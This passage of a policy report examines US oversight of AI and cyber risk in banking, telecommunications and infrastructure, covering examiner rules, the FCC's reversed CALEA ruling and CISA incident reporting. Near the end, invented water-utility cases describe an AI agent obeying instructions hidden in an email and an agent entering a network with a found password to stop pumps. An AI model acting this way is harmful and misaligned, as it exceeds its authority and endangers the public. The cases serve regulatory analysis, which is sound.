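Examiners had meanwhile started asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, three leading US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, according to unnamed sources in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The same sources said the regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, used AI agents for cyber defense and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

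The questions show an advantage of supervision over fixed rules. Examiners could ask about agents within months of becoming worried about them, even though their guidance on models excluded agents. A bank that couldn't answer might also improve its controls before the next visit.

State supervisors were more specific. In September their national association published questions, document requests and risk levels that examiners could use to inspect a bank's AI. This could matter most for smaller banks, which the federal guidance on models generally doesn't cover. State attorneys general also asked Congress to bring AI agents under closer oversight, the opposite of the federal agencies' approach (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

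European supervisors put more emphasis on recovery. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank pressed banks to improve their plans for recovering from attacks. Officials feared that AI could seriously disrupt markets sooner than they had expected, and an executive at a large European bank worried that this could happen within six months. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had just reported that someone in China had probably used two AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, in a hack on South Korean banks.

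Recovery plans help whether an attacker or the bank's own AI causes the damage, because a bank with a clean copy of its payment records can rebuild them before it knows why the originals are wrong. The plans do less to prevent an AI agent from making harmful decisions.

### Secrecy and discretion

Banks have long complained that supervision gives examiners too much discretion. One supporter of the 2026 changes told the agencies that broad use of matters requiring attention had moved decisions from public rulemaking to "private supervision" of one bank at a time. If one examiner demands a full test of an AI agent and another accepts a short memo, two similar banks face different rules, and neither can easily learn how the other was treated. Utilities also complain that CIP audits are inconsistent, but they can compare an auditor's demand with a published standard.

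Secrecy has advantages too. A bank may speak more openly about a weak model if its answer will not appear in the news, and a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. But the public cannot tell whether examiners have found problems with AI agents, or whether banks fixed them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, so even repeated private warnings may not get a bank to fix its problems.

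The OCC and FDIC responded to the complaints about discretion with a joint rule, which took effect on November 2, 2026. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains the new tests. Examiners can now issue a matter requiring attention only if a bank has broken a banking-related law or if an imprudent practice has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm to the bank or a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. To call a practice unsafe or unsound, the agencies must show that such harm has happened or is likely. Some courts had used an older test that covered practices whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss.

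For lesser concerns, examiners can make a "supervisory observation", which leaves the bank to decide what to do. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that a bank's failure to fix a problem is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, even when examiners have issued a formal finding. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

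Suppose the payments agent wrongly freezes 20,000 accounts for two days. Some customers miss their rent, and the bank pays $10 million in compensation. If the bank earns $5 billion a year, the cost is 0.2 percent of its profit and may not count as material financial harm. Unless the bank had broken a law, an examiner might be able to offer only an observation. The agencies will treat smaller harms as material at riskier or more complex banks, so examiners could do more in some cases.

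In February, five Democratic senators asked the agencies to withdraw the proposal. They objected mainly that examiners would have to wait until harm was likely, and that the agencies had not made clear how much harm would count as material (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Blumenthal Call On OCC and FDIC*, 2026). Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* that Senator Elizabeth Warren later urged regulators to drop the limits because of AI-enabled risks.

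The agencies replied to critics that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks instead of paperwork, and that examiners could still act on bad procedures that met the new tests. Their focus on material risks is reasonable, since a long list of minor findings can distract a bank from a dangerous one. But the tests suit AI poorly when most of the harm falls on customers. Examiners also apply them to one bank at a time, so they may miss a flaw in a model that hundreds of banks use.

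Political leaders can also weaken supervision without changing a formal rule. The Federal Reserve created a program in 2023 to supervise banks' use of new technologies, mainly cryptocurrency, and ended it two years later, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman*. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. The remaining examiners could end up asking banks less about AI, even if their legal powers stayed the same.

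The market access rule has been harder to remove because repealing it would require a formal rulemaking. The same is true of the new limits on OCC and FDIC examiners. Future regulators could extend the guidance on models to AI agents fairly quickly, but restoring those examiners' earlier discretion would take another rulemaking.

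## Telecommunications: binding duties adopted and withdrawn

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone, wireless, cable and satellite companies, usually has to find a specific legal power for each duty it imposes, whereas bank examiners can question almost any practice they consider imprudent. In January 2025 the FCC used a wiretapping law to require carriers to secure their networks. It withdrew that duty ten months later, under new leadership.

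### What the FCC can require

Licensing gives the FCC some of its strongest powers. Companies need its permission to use many radio frequencies or bring an undersea cable ashore, and it can attach conditions to that permission or revoke it. Carriers must also report significant outages to the FCC and warn any emergency call centers the outage may affect, as the FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) explains. A carrier would have to report a large enough outage even if its own AI had caused it.

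The FCC can keep equipment it considers a national security threat off the US market and attach conditions to subsidies. Carriers in some rural programs must have plans for managing cybersecurity and supplier risks, according to the FCC's January ruling, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

That ruling relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires carriers to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to a suspect's calls. Under section 105, a carrier must ensure that nobody can activate a wiretap inside its "switching premises" without lawful authorization and the "affirmative intervention" of one of its employees.

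The FCC has less power over broadband than over phone service. Federal law lets it regulate telecommunications services, such as ordinary phone calls, much more heavily than information services. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that broadband is an information service, rejecting the FCC's latest attempt to treat it like phone service. CALEA partly avoids this problem because it has its own, broader definition of a carrier. In 2005 the FCC decided that this definition covered broadband companies with their own networks, and a court agreed.

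Congress can also limit the FCC by repealing a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which stops an agency from issuing substantially the same rule again without a new law. In August 2025 appeals judges upheld FCC rules that require carriers to report data breaches, rejecting industry groups' argument that the rules were too similar to ones Congress had repealed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Court Finds FCC Data Breach Rules Not Blocked by Congressional Review Act* (2025). The full court reheard the case in October 2026, Neenan (2026) reported in *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*. If the carriers win, one vote in Congress might block a wider range of later rules, which could make repeal a more serious threat to any future AI rule.

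### Emergency calls after the 2012 derecho

In June 2012 a derecho, a fast-moving line of severe windstorms, hit the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic with little warning. The FCC found that it left 3.6 million people in six states without 911 service. In West Virginia, 11 call centers could not receive emergency calls for as long as 12 hours. FCC staff concluded that companies would have avoided the failures if they had followed the industry's own best practices and sound engineering principles.

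In December 2013 the FCC turned those practices into a binding rule. Companies that routed 911 calls or delivered them to call centers had to certify every year what they had done in three areas:

- **Separate circuits:** removing single points of failure, so that one cut cable would not stop emergency calls.
- **Backup power:** keeping important switching offices fully working through a blackout, and testing the equipment.
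- **Monitoring:** watching the network over physically separate links, so that one failure would not hide others.

A company could use different measures if the FCC considered them reasonably sufficient to keep 911 reliable. A company official had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury, according to the FCC's *Reliability of covered 911 service providers* (2021). This was a sensible compromise between prescribing methods and letting companies choose them freely. Companies with unusual equipment could explain what they did instead, and the official had a personal reason to check the facts. But the FCC still relied on each company's own account unless it investigated.

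The rule also became outdated because the FCC had written it mainly for the old phone network, in which local phone companies carried 911 calls through central switches. As emergency networks moved to internet technology, large outages across several states became more common, often in equipment that the rule did not cover. The FCC acknowledged in 2014 that it might need to update the rule, but did not complete a major revision until June 2026.

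The new version covers more of the companies that carry 911 traffic over internet-based networks or supply callers' locations. It also ends the annual certification, which the FCC had previously decided to keep. After an 18-month transition, each company will file a new certification and update it only when something material changes. State and local 911 authorities will be able to see the filings.

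This will reduce paperwork, but a yearly deadline at least made an official look at the network again. Now a company must first recognize that a change is material. Handing the routing of emergency calls to an AI agent ought to count as material, and the FCC could remove any doubt by saying so.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap law

In September 2024, news reports revealed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had broken into US carriers. The group infiltrated at least eight communications companies. The hackers reportedly gained access to equipment that carriers use for lawful wiretaps, and may have gone unnoticed for months. They also took data from presidential campaigns, as Starks (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*.

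The FCC responded on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration. CALEA requires carriers to control "any interception", which the FCC read to include interception by hackers as well as by police. Early drafts of the law had covered only court-ordered or lawfully authorized interceptions, but Congress removed that limit. The FCC concluded that carriers already had a legal duty to keep hackers out.

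The FCC said carriers would be unlikely to meet this duty without basic protections such as changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and fixing known flaws. It wanted each carrier to apply them across the whole company, because a hacker who gets into an office computer may be able to reach a phone switch from there. The ruling took effect immediately.

The FCC also proposed a rule for a much wider group, including broadband companies, broadcasters and satellite operators. They would have to adopt and carry out plans for managing cybersecurity and supplier risks, and certify every year that they had done so.

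### The November reversal

In February 2025, the carriers' main trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. The FCC did so on November 20 by a 2–1 vote, in an order with the same title, *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). The two decisions differed on both the law and the likely results.

| Question | January ruling | November order |
|---|---|---|
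| Can the FCC act without writing rules first? | Yes, it can clarify a duty that is already in the statute | No, it can enforce only its own CALEA rules, while courts enforce the statute |
| Which systems does the duty cover? | Systems across the company, because hackers can move between them | Only those within the "switching premises" |
| What counts as interception? | Any unauthorized interception, whoever carries it out | Capturing messages as they travel, not copying stored data |
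| Would the ruling improve security? | Yes, by making basic protections a legal duty | No, it was vague, ignored differences between carriers and would discourage cooperation |

The phrase "switching premises" makes it hard to apply section 105 to a carrier's office computers, although the FCC had earlier counted some routers as part of those premises. The objection about enforcement is a weaker reason to drop the whole effort. The November majority described rulemaking with public comment as the proper way to implement CALEA, but it withdrew the proposed rule before the comment period began.

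On practical grounds, the majority argued that voluntary cooperation was working. In October, the trade associations had told the FCC that carriers were fixing flaws faster, reviewing who had access to their systems, closing unnecessary connections and searching for intruders. Leading carriers had also set up a center for sharing information about threats. FCC chairman Brendan Carr added that intelligence officials had warned that regulation at that moment would deter cooperation.

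These steps probably helped, but the evidence for them came mostly from the associations that wanted the ruling withdrawn. The associations described what some carriers had done "where practical", and the FCC did not set a standard for checking the results. The majority also argued that the January ruling did not suit the threat, but it acknowledged that the hackers had used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which the ruling's basic protections were meant to address.

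The ruling's vagueness was a more serious problem. A small rural carrier could not tell which flaws to fix first, how quickly to fix them, or when it had done enough. A rule with deadlines and different duties for large and small carriers could have solved that problem.

Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, supported cooperation but wrote that it "is not a substitute for obligation". Gomez pointed out that the existing duties the majority listed, under securities law, state law and other FCC rules, had not prevented the attack. Without a standard, nobody could judge after the next breach whether a carrier had taken the right precautions. Gomez had proposed a bipartisan rulemaking to refine the requirements, but the majority declined.

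The same majority accepted binding duties where it thought the FCC clearly had the legal power to impose them. In August 2025, for example, the FCC had required undersea cable operators to create and implement cybersecurity plans. The dispute was therefore about both which duties the law allowed and whether carriers should have any.

### What has happened since

The trade associations welcomed the reversal in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) because it let carriers "retain the agility they need". But in July 2026 GAO concluded that the reversal was itself a rule, which the FCC should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The FCC had argued that it was simply reconsidering a decision in a particular proceeding. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026) rejects this because the order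 set policy for carriers in general.

GAO's decision could allow Congress to use the special procedure for disapproving rules against the reversal. A disapproval would leave the reversal with no legal force, but the president could veto it. The decision did not by itself restore the January ruling.

Congress has since considered only voluntary standards. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create a working group of carriers, suppliers, experts and agencies. The group would write best practices within 18 months and review them every two years or after a major incident. Independent assessors could certify carriers that chose to take part. Cruz said rigid federal mandates "quickly become outdated", and the history of the 911 rule gives that argument some support.

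The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in November, but its Democratic members boycotted the meeting. *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the boycott left the future of several bipartisan bills uncertain. The committee also approved a nominee who would give Republicans a 3–1 majority on the FCC, so the FCC seems unlikely to revive the January ruling soon.

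Federal officials still describe Salt Typhoon as a threat. Some worry that public apathy has weakened support for telecom security rules, according to Starks. Unlike the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, Salt Typhoon's spying caused no disruption the public could see.

### Paying carriers to remove equipment

Carriers have accepted one expensive security duty with much less resistance, partly because the federal government agreed to pay. A 2020 law required the FCC to reimburse smaller carriers for removing and replacing network equipment, mainly from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, that posed a national security risk. A rural carrier could not switch this equipment off without replacing it, because its customers would lose service.

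Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, while approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC could at first cover only about 39.5 percent of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. A hypothetical carrier with 20,000 customers and a $10 million replacement bill would therefore have to cover about $6 million itself, or about $300 per customer. That money would buy equipment that did much the same job as the old equipment, while most of the security benefit went to the rest of the country.

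Many carriers asked for more time. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the FCC distributed more money the following spring. Most carriers then had until May 8, 2026, to finish. By mid-June carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, up from 13 in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026).

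Full funding and a firm deadline arrived together, so it is unclear which contributed more to the increase. Companies also faced obstacles other than money. *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on May 1 the FCC gave 26 companies extra time because of problems such as supply disruptions and permit delays. More than six years after Congress passed the law, over half the projects were still unfinished.

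Carriers that took the money had to accept inspections and report their progress every 90 days. A carrier that broke the rules and did not correct the problem could have to repay everything it had received. In May the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that had refused inspectors access to two sites.

Most AI oversight requirements would cost much less than replacing a network. An inventory or an incident report needs staff time but no new towers. But a fallback could be expensive if a small carrier had to keep engineers on duty mainly in case its AI failed. If that requirement were unfunded, it might lead to the same requests for delay.

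### AI in network operations

Besides looking for intruders, AI can help a carrier predict equipment failures, steer traffic around congestion, and power down radios at cell sites when few people are using them. Mobile networks have adjusted some of their settings automatically for years. An AI agent could go further and diagnose a fault, choose a remedy, and apply it at thousands of sites before an engineer has checked any of them.

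The security rules that the FCC listed in its November 2025 order do not mention the AI that carriers use to run their networks. The FCC's best-known action on AI is a 2024 ruling that restrictions on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices. That year it also asked its advisory council on network security and reliability (CSRIC) to study how AI could improve carriers' networks, but CSRIC's recommendations do not bind carriers.

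Some of the FCC's general rules would still apply to that AI, because they cover the network no matter what software controls it. These rules partly meet the seven duties.

| Duty | What these rules require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 911 providers label and audit critical circuits under the 2013 rule | Which systems use AI |
| Testing before use | 911 providers test backup power under the 2013 rule | Whether an AI tool makes good decisions |
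| Human control with a fallback | A carrier's employee must approve each wiretap, and 911 networks need backup routes | Human control over other automated actions |
| Change control | 911 providers will update their certifications after material changes | Review of a model before each update |
| Incident reporting | Carriers report significant outages | AI errors that cause smaller failures |
| Supplier assurance | Bans on some equipment, and supplier-risk plans in some subsidy programs | Evidence that a supplier's AI is accurate |
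| Independent audit | The FCC can investigate 911 certifications | Routine outside checks of AI |

CALEA's wiretap rule restricts AI the most of these. It requires a person to take part in activating a wiretap, so a carrier could not let an AI agent do it alone. Congress wrote the rule in 1994 to prevent unauthorized surveillance, but the same wording would work for other actions that are dangerous and hard to undo, such as shutting down every cell site in a city.

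The 911 rules fit AI less well. Suppose a company sends emergency calls over two fiber lines in different counties, so that no single cut can stop them. If one AI agent controls both lines, its software is a single point of failure, because one bad command could shut down both. A reliability rule could cover this by requiring a way to keep calls moving with the agent switched off.

### Utilities' dependence on carriers

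Electric utilities generally depend on outside carriers for some links to their plants and substations. *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure* (2025), a paper from the federal Idaho National Laboratory, explains that the CIP standards mostly apply only within a utility's own protected network. One standard protects certain data passing between control centers, but the rules largely don't cover the links from control centers to power plants and substations.

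The gap dates from the early 2000s, when regulators hesitated to impose grid rules on carriers because FERC had no authority over them. The FCC regulates the carriers but has no authority over the operational traffic they carry for utilities. INL therefore concludes that no agency has clear authority over the security of the whole path.

In June 2025, an Energy Department advisory committee called utilities' dependence on telecommunications carriers a "black box risk". A utility can inspect its own control room, but it may not know how a carrier manages the network outside or which software can change that network.

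A 2022 attack on Viasat, a satellite company, shows how such a failure could reach a power company. Hackers used Viasat's management system to send harmful updates to tens of thousands of modems in Europe. A wind turbine company lost contact with 5,800 turbines. The turbines kept producing power, but workers had to restore each connection by hand, which took almost two months. An AI agent with authority to update a carrier's equipment could cause similar damage by mistake.

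Suppose a carrier's AI agent sends a faulty setting to its routers, and a utility loses contact with 40 substations. Power may stay on, but control-room staff can no longer see a developing overload or operate the equipment remotely. This could happen even if the utility followed every CIP standard. The carrier might not have to report the failure, because the FCC's outage thresholds depend largely on the number of users affected, which here is small.

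INL recommends that utilities encrypt their traffic, control suppliers' access and put security requirements in purchase contracts. Encryption can stop an intruder from reading or forging commands, but it doesn't help if the connection fails. The utility then needs another route, such as a second carrier or its own radio network, or enough staff to operate substations on site. A second carrier helps less if it leases the same fiber or uses the same AI supplier as the first.

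Carriers depend on utilities too, because switches and cell sites need electricity. If a carrier's AI failed during a blackout, repair crews could lose contact with the control room, and the power might stay off long enough to drain the batteries at the carrier's other sites.

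## Federal AI guidance for infrastructure operators

Since 2023 the federal government has published increasingly specific advice on how infrastructure operators should manage AI, but has not made any of it binding. Outside banking, most operators have no examiner who asks whether they follow it. The closest thing to a binding requirement across all sectors is a rule on reporting cyber incidents, which was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026.

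### The 2023 risk assessments

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. It required each sector agency to assess the risks of AI in its sector within 90 days and every year after that. This requirement applied to the agencies, so utilities and banks did not have to supply data or change their practices.

Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares them with six basic steps of risk assessment, and no assessment completed all six. All 17 identified ways their sector used or might use AI, and 16 proposed safeguards, such as fail-safe systems and kill switches. But only one considered how likely its risks were, and none fully measured the level of risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with the harm it would do. Ten did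 not match their safeguards to particular risks at all.

A hypothetical example shows why likelihood matters. Suppose a forecasting tool makes a $50,000 mistake 20 times a year, while an AI controller causes a $10 million outage once every 50 years. The outage costs 200 times as much as a single forecasting mistake, but the tool's mistakes cost $1 million in an average year and the controller's outages only $200,000. An agency that looked only at the size of each failure would rank the controller as the greater risk, even though the forecasting tool has the higher average cost.

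The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data on how their sectors used AI. The Department of Homeland Security had also given them a template that did not include likelihood. With so few recorded AI failures, any probability estimate would have been rough, but even a wide range could have helped an agency decide which risks to address first.

In their assessments, agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and reported that their sectors had mostly adopted it for work that was already partly automated. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security drew on the assessments to write voluntary safety guidelines for operators.

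### The Homeland Security framework

In November 2024 the department published a broader document, the Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure. The department consulted the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on the framework, an advisory committee it had set up in response to Biden's order. The board's members included chief executives of technology and infrastructure companies, as well as people from civil society.

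The framework divides responsibility among the organizations that supply, use and oversee AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes its main recommendations:

- **Cloud providers** should check the hardware and software they buy, test their systems, manage vulnerabilities and encrypt customers' data.
- **AI developers** should test models for bias, vulnerabilities and ways they could fail. They should also support independent assessments of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure.
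- **Operators** should protect their AI systems with strong cybersecurity and tell the public in a meaningful way how they use AI to provide services.

It also covers civil society and government bodies.

The recommendation on independent assessments could help operators most, because a small electric cooperative cannot realistically test a large supplier's model itself. But the framework gives the cooperative no power over the supplier. If the supplier refuses to share its test results, the cooperative can only cite the framework, buy from someone else or go without. The framework is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties.

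President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, days before the agencies' second round of assessments was due. That month Homeland Security also ended all memberships on its advisory committees, which left the AI board without members. The framework remained available as advice, and CISA's web page *Partner AI Publications* still listed it that March.

In 2024 Homeland Security agreed with GAO that it should improve its template for AI risk assessments, and expected to finish by March 31, 2025. By February 2026 the department had postponed that date to March 31, 2027, according to GAO, because the administration had paused a wider infrastructure policy for review. Even if the department meets the new date, agencies will have waited more than three years for a template that covers how likely AI failures are.

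### AI that touches physical equipment

The most detailed federal advice came out under Trump. NSA (2025) announced *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* on December 3, 2025, as joint guidance from US agencies and their counterparts in six other countries. CISA and an Australian agency led the writing. The guidance covers the use of machine learning, language models and AI agents near industrial equipment, and it addresses most of the seven duties.

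| Duty | What the guidance recommends |
|---|---|
| Inventory | List the AI components and everything that relies on them |
| Testing before use | Test on separate equipment, then in more realistic conditions, before going live |
| Human control with a fallback | Limit AI's active control unless a person is involved, and keep a way back to ordinary automation or manual operation |
| Change control | Keep checking models for accuracy, and try them in simulation before deployment |
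| Incident reporting | Include AI failures, as well as attacks on AI, in incident response plans |
| Supplier assurance | Use contracts to learn what AI a product contains, where the supplier hosts the model, and whether it has shown signs of giving bad advice |
| Independent audit | Audit regularly, or get proof that the supplier has done so |

The guidance goes further than the CIP standards. It warns about drift and advises operators to set a performance level below which they switch back to a system without AI. It also advises them to send data out of the control network to the AI, instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into the network. A model that predicts when a generator will fail can then receive temperature readings without having access to the generator's controls.

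The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" about industrial equipment, partly because they can invent plausible but false answers.

Much of the rest of the guidance would be hard to enforce as written. In one example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its success measures are 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in equipment effectiveness. The company also wants false alarms to be "rare" and detection to be "reliable", but does not put a number on either. An AI tool could meet all three success measures and still miss a failure that injures someone. A binding rule would need to limit missed failures, or at least require each operator to set a limit and show how it tested the tool against it.

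One reason for this vagueness, which the guidance acknowledges, is that existing international standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and engineers do not yet know whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. An agency could still require an inventory or a drill before those questions are settled.

### NIST's framework and the planned profile

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before Biden's order, so revoking the order did not affect it. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organization that builds or uses AI. It has four functions:

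- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and what the organization's policies are.
- **Map:** work out where and how the organization uses AI, and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to reduce first, and act on them.

The framework adds fairly little to the model risk management that banks already do. It could be a useful start for a water utility with no such tradition, but it does not explain how to test an AI system that controls a pump.

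NIST is trying to fill that gap with a profile, a version of the framework for a particular setting. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note of April 7. The profile would help operators choose ways to manage risk and turn them into requirements that their suppliers can act on. It would also address problems that matter more in infrastructure than in an office, such as old equipment and the need to fail safely.

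One planned subject is deterministic behavior, which means always giving the same response to the same input. This is hard for language models because developers usually build some randomness into their answers. One solution is a fixed limit like the one suggested for the bank's payments agent. The model might output any pump speed, but a simple controller would block speeds outside the safe range.

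NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* invites operators, suppliers and regulators to join a mailing list and an online discussion group. The concept note for the profile asked them to contribute examples and later comment on drafts, but gave no date for the finished version. Open participation should make the advice more practical, though small utilities will find it harder to take part than companies with staff to spare.

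A voluntary profile can become more important if someone with legal power adopts it. A state commission could refer to it in an order, or a utility could write it into a purchase contract. Montana already refers to NIST's framework in a law on AI-controlled infrastructure. The profile could be easier to use in these ways if it separated steps that an outsider can check from general advice.

### The June 2026 order

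Trump signed his main order on AI and infrastructure security, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigns duties to federal agencies and offers operators help without requiring anything of them.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA had until July 2 to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse would find and confirm software flaws, coordinate the search for them so that groups did not interfere with each other, and help distribute patches. CISA also had to make security tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, these tools could include "covered frontier models", AI models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold.

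Agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary process for the developers of those models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer could then choose partners for early access, partly to strengthen infrastructure. If a utility's security team got early access, it might find and fix flaws before criminals got a similar model.

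The order is a sensible response to AI-enabled attacks, and free or cheaper tools help the many small operators that have too little money. It does much less to address failures of an operator's own AI. A community bank could use an advanced model to look for security flaws in its software, but the order doesn't require anyone to check whether the bank has given that model too much access.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory licensing or approval system for new models, a limit that concerns developers rather than operators. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so it would not prevent FERC from directing NERC to write a standard for AI in grid operations.

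### Do operators follow the guidance?

There is little evidence on whether federal AI guidance has changed what infrastructure operators do. The American Hospital Association (2025) told its members that the operational technology guidance could help them use AI in energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems. This shows that the guidance circulated, but not that any hospital changed how it tests or installs AI.

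A 2026 study by the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, draws more directly on operators' experience. The alliance asked security chiefs in defense, finance, health care, energy and information technology what was failing as they deployed AI and which governance practices had proved insufficient. All of their organizations already ran AI at production scale. Larry Clinton, the alliance's president, announced that it would present the full results of the first two phases at a congressional briefing on September 2.

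The answers to these questions could show where existing advice falls short, but not how many operators follow it. The alliance designed the project around its own policy model, in which companies commit to good security and the government provides incentives and legal certainty instead of relying mainly on mandates. A finding in favor of incentives would therefore be weak evidence that they work better than mandates. Clinton accepts that market forces alone will not produce enough security, because much of the benefit goes to others.

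Clinton also argues that the same models and suppliers appear in all five sectors, so separate rules for each would multiply costs without adding security. This makes sense for supplier assurance, since one good test of a shared model could serve both a bank and a utility, but less so for manual fallbacks. Running a substation by hand has almost nothing in common with reviewing payments by hand, and inspecting them takes different skills.

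Investor-owned utilities made limited use of the voluntary measures against Stuxnet, which gives some reason to doubt that advice alone will be enough. Responses to New York's inventory order could soon provide better evidence on AI.

### The federal incident-reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the law behind CISA's long-delayed reporting rule. Operators covered by the rule would have 72 hours to report a serious incident once they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though many operators must report to their own regulators.

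Under the 2024 proposal, an incident would be reportable if it caused any one of four kinds of harm: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; a significant disruption of operations; or a significant compromise through a third party. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that the affected computers would not have to be critical themselves. A utility might therefore have to report an attack on its billing system even if the power stayed on.

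CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that CISA then planned public meetings for March and April 2026 but had to postpone them because the department's funding lapsed. CISA held the meetings in June and sent the rule to the White House on October 1. The review can take up to 90 days, until December 30, and was still pending on November 10.

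At the meetings, many participants wanted CISA to stop covering companies simply because of their size. Some warned that a broad definition of an incident would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. CISA repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective tests, but did not promise to narrow the rule.

Companies also want to avoid reporting the same event several times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. CIRCIA allows a company to skip the report to CISA if it has sent a substantially similar one to another agency that shares it with CISA, but the 2024 proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing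 requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

Under the law, a company that fails to report could face a subpoena and suspension from federal business, and lying in a report can be a crime. But regulators may not punish a company based on what its report contains. They can still use reports to justify a rule for a whole sector, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies*.

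This arrangement would also be good for AI failures. Under similar protections, a utility could admit that its AI had failed without giving a regulator evidence for a fine, and the regulator could still learn that the same model was failing elsewhere.

### Would an AI failure count without an attacker?

Probably not in most cases. The 2024 proposal defines a cyber incident as an event that actually jeopardizes information or a computer system "without lawful authority", as Covington's *CISA Proposes Rules for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) notes. Three invented cases at a water utility show how much depends on that phrase:

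- A hacker hides instructions in a supplier's email, and the utility's AI agent follows them and shuts down the pumps. This would probably count if the disruption were serious, because the hacker had no authority over the system.
- The utility's AI gradually becomes less accurate and shuts down the same pumps by mistake. This probably would not count, because the utility had authorized the AI to control them.
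- Another company's AI agent finds a password, enters the utility's network without permission and stops the pumps, though no person told it to. This could count, because the agent had no authority to be there.

The customers lose their water in all three cases, and the utility may not know at first which one has happened. If its engineers suspect their own AI, they might not reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred until they find the hacker's email several days later. The 72-hour reporting period would start only then.

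CISA's new voluntary reporting form, introduced on November 9, is poorly suited to ordinary AI failures. It asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat, and a failure caused by model drift fits none of these categories.

The final rule could differ from the proposal, but CISA has limited freedom to change the phrase "without lawful authority" because it comes from the statute. Congress could instead require a report whenever an AI system causes a serious enough loss of service, whatever the reason. The FCC's outage rules already work this way for carriers. An operator would then need to know only how much harm had occurred to decide whether to report.

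### Bills in Congress and an AI sector

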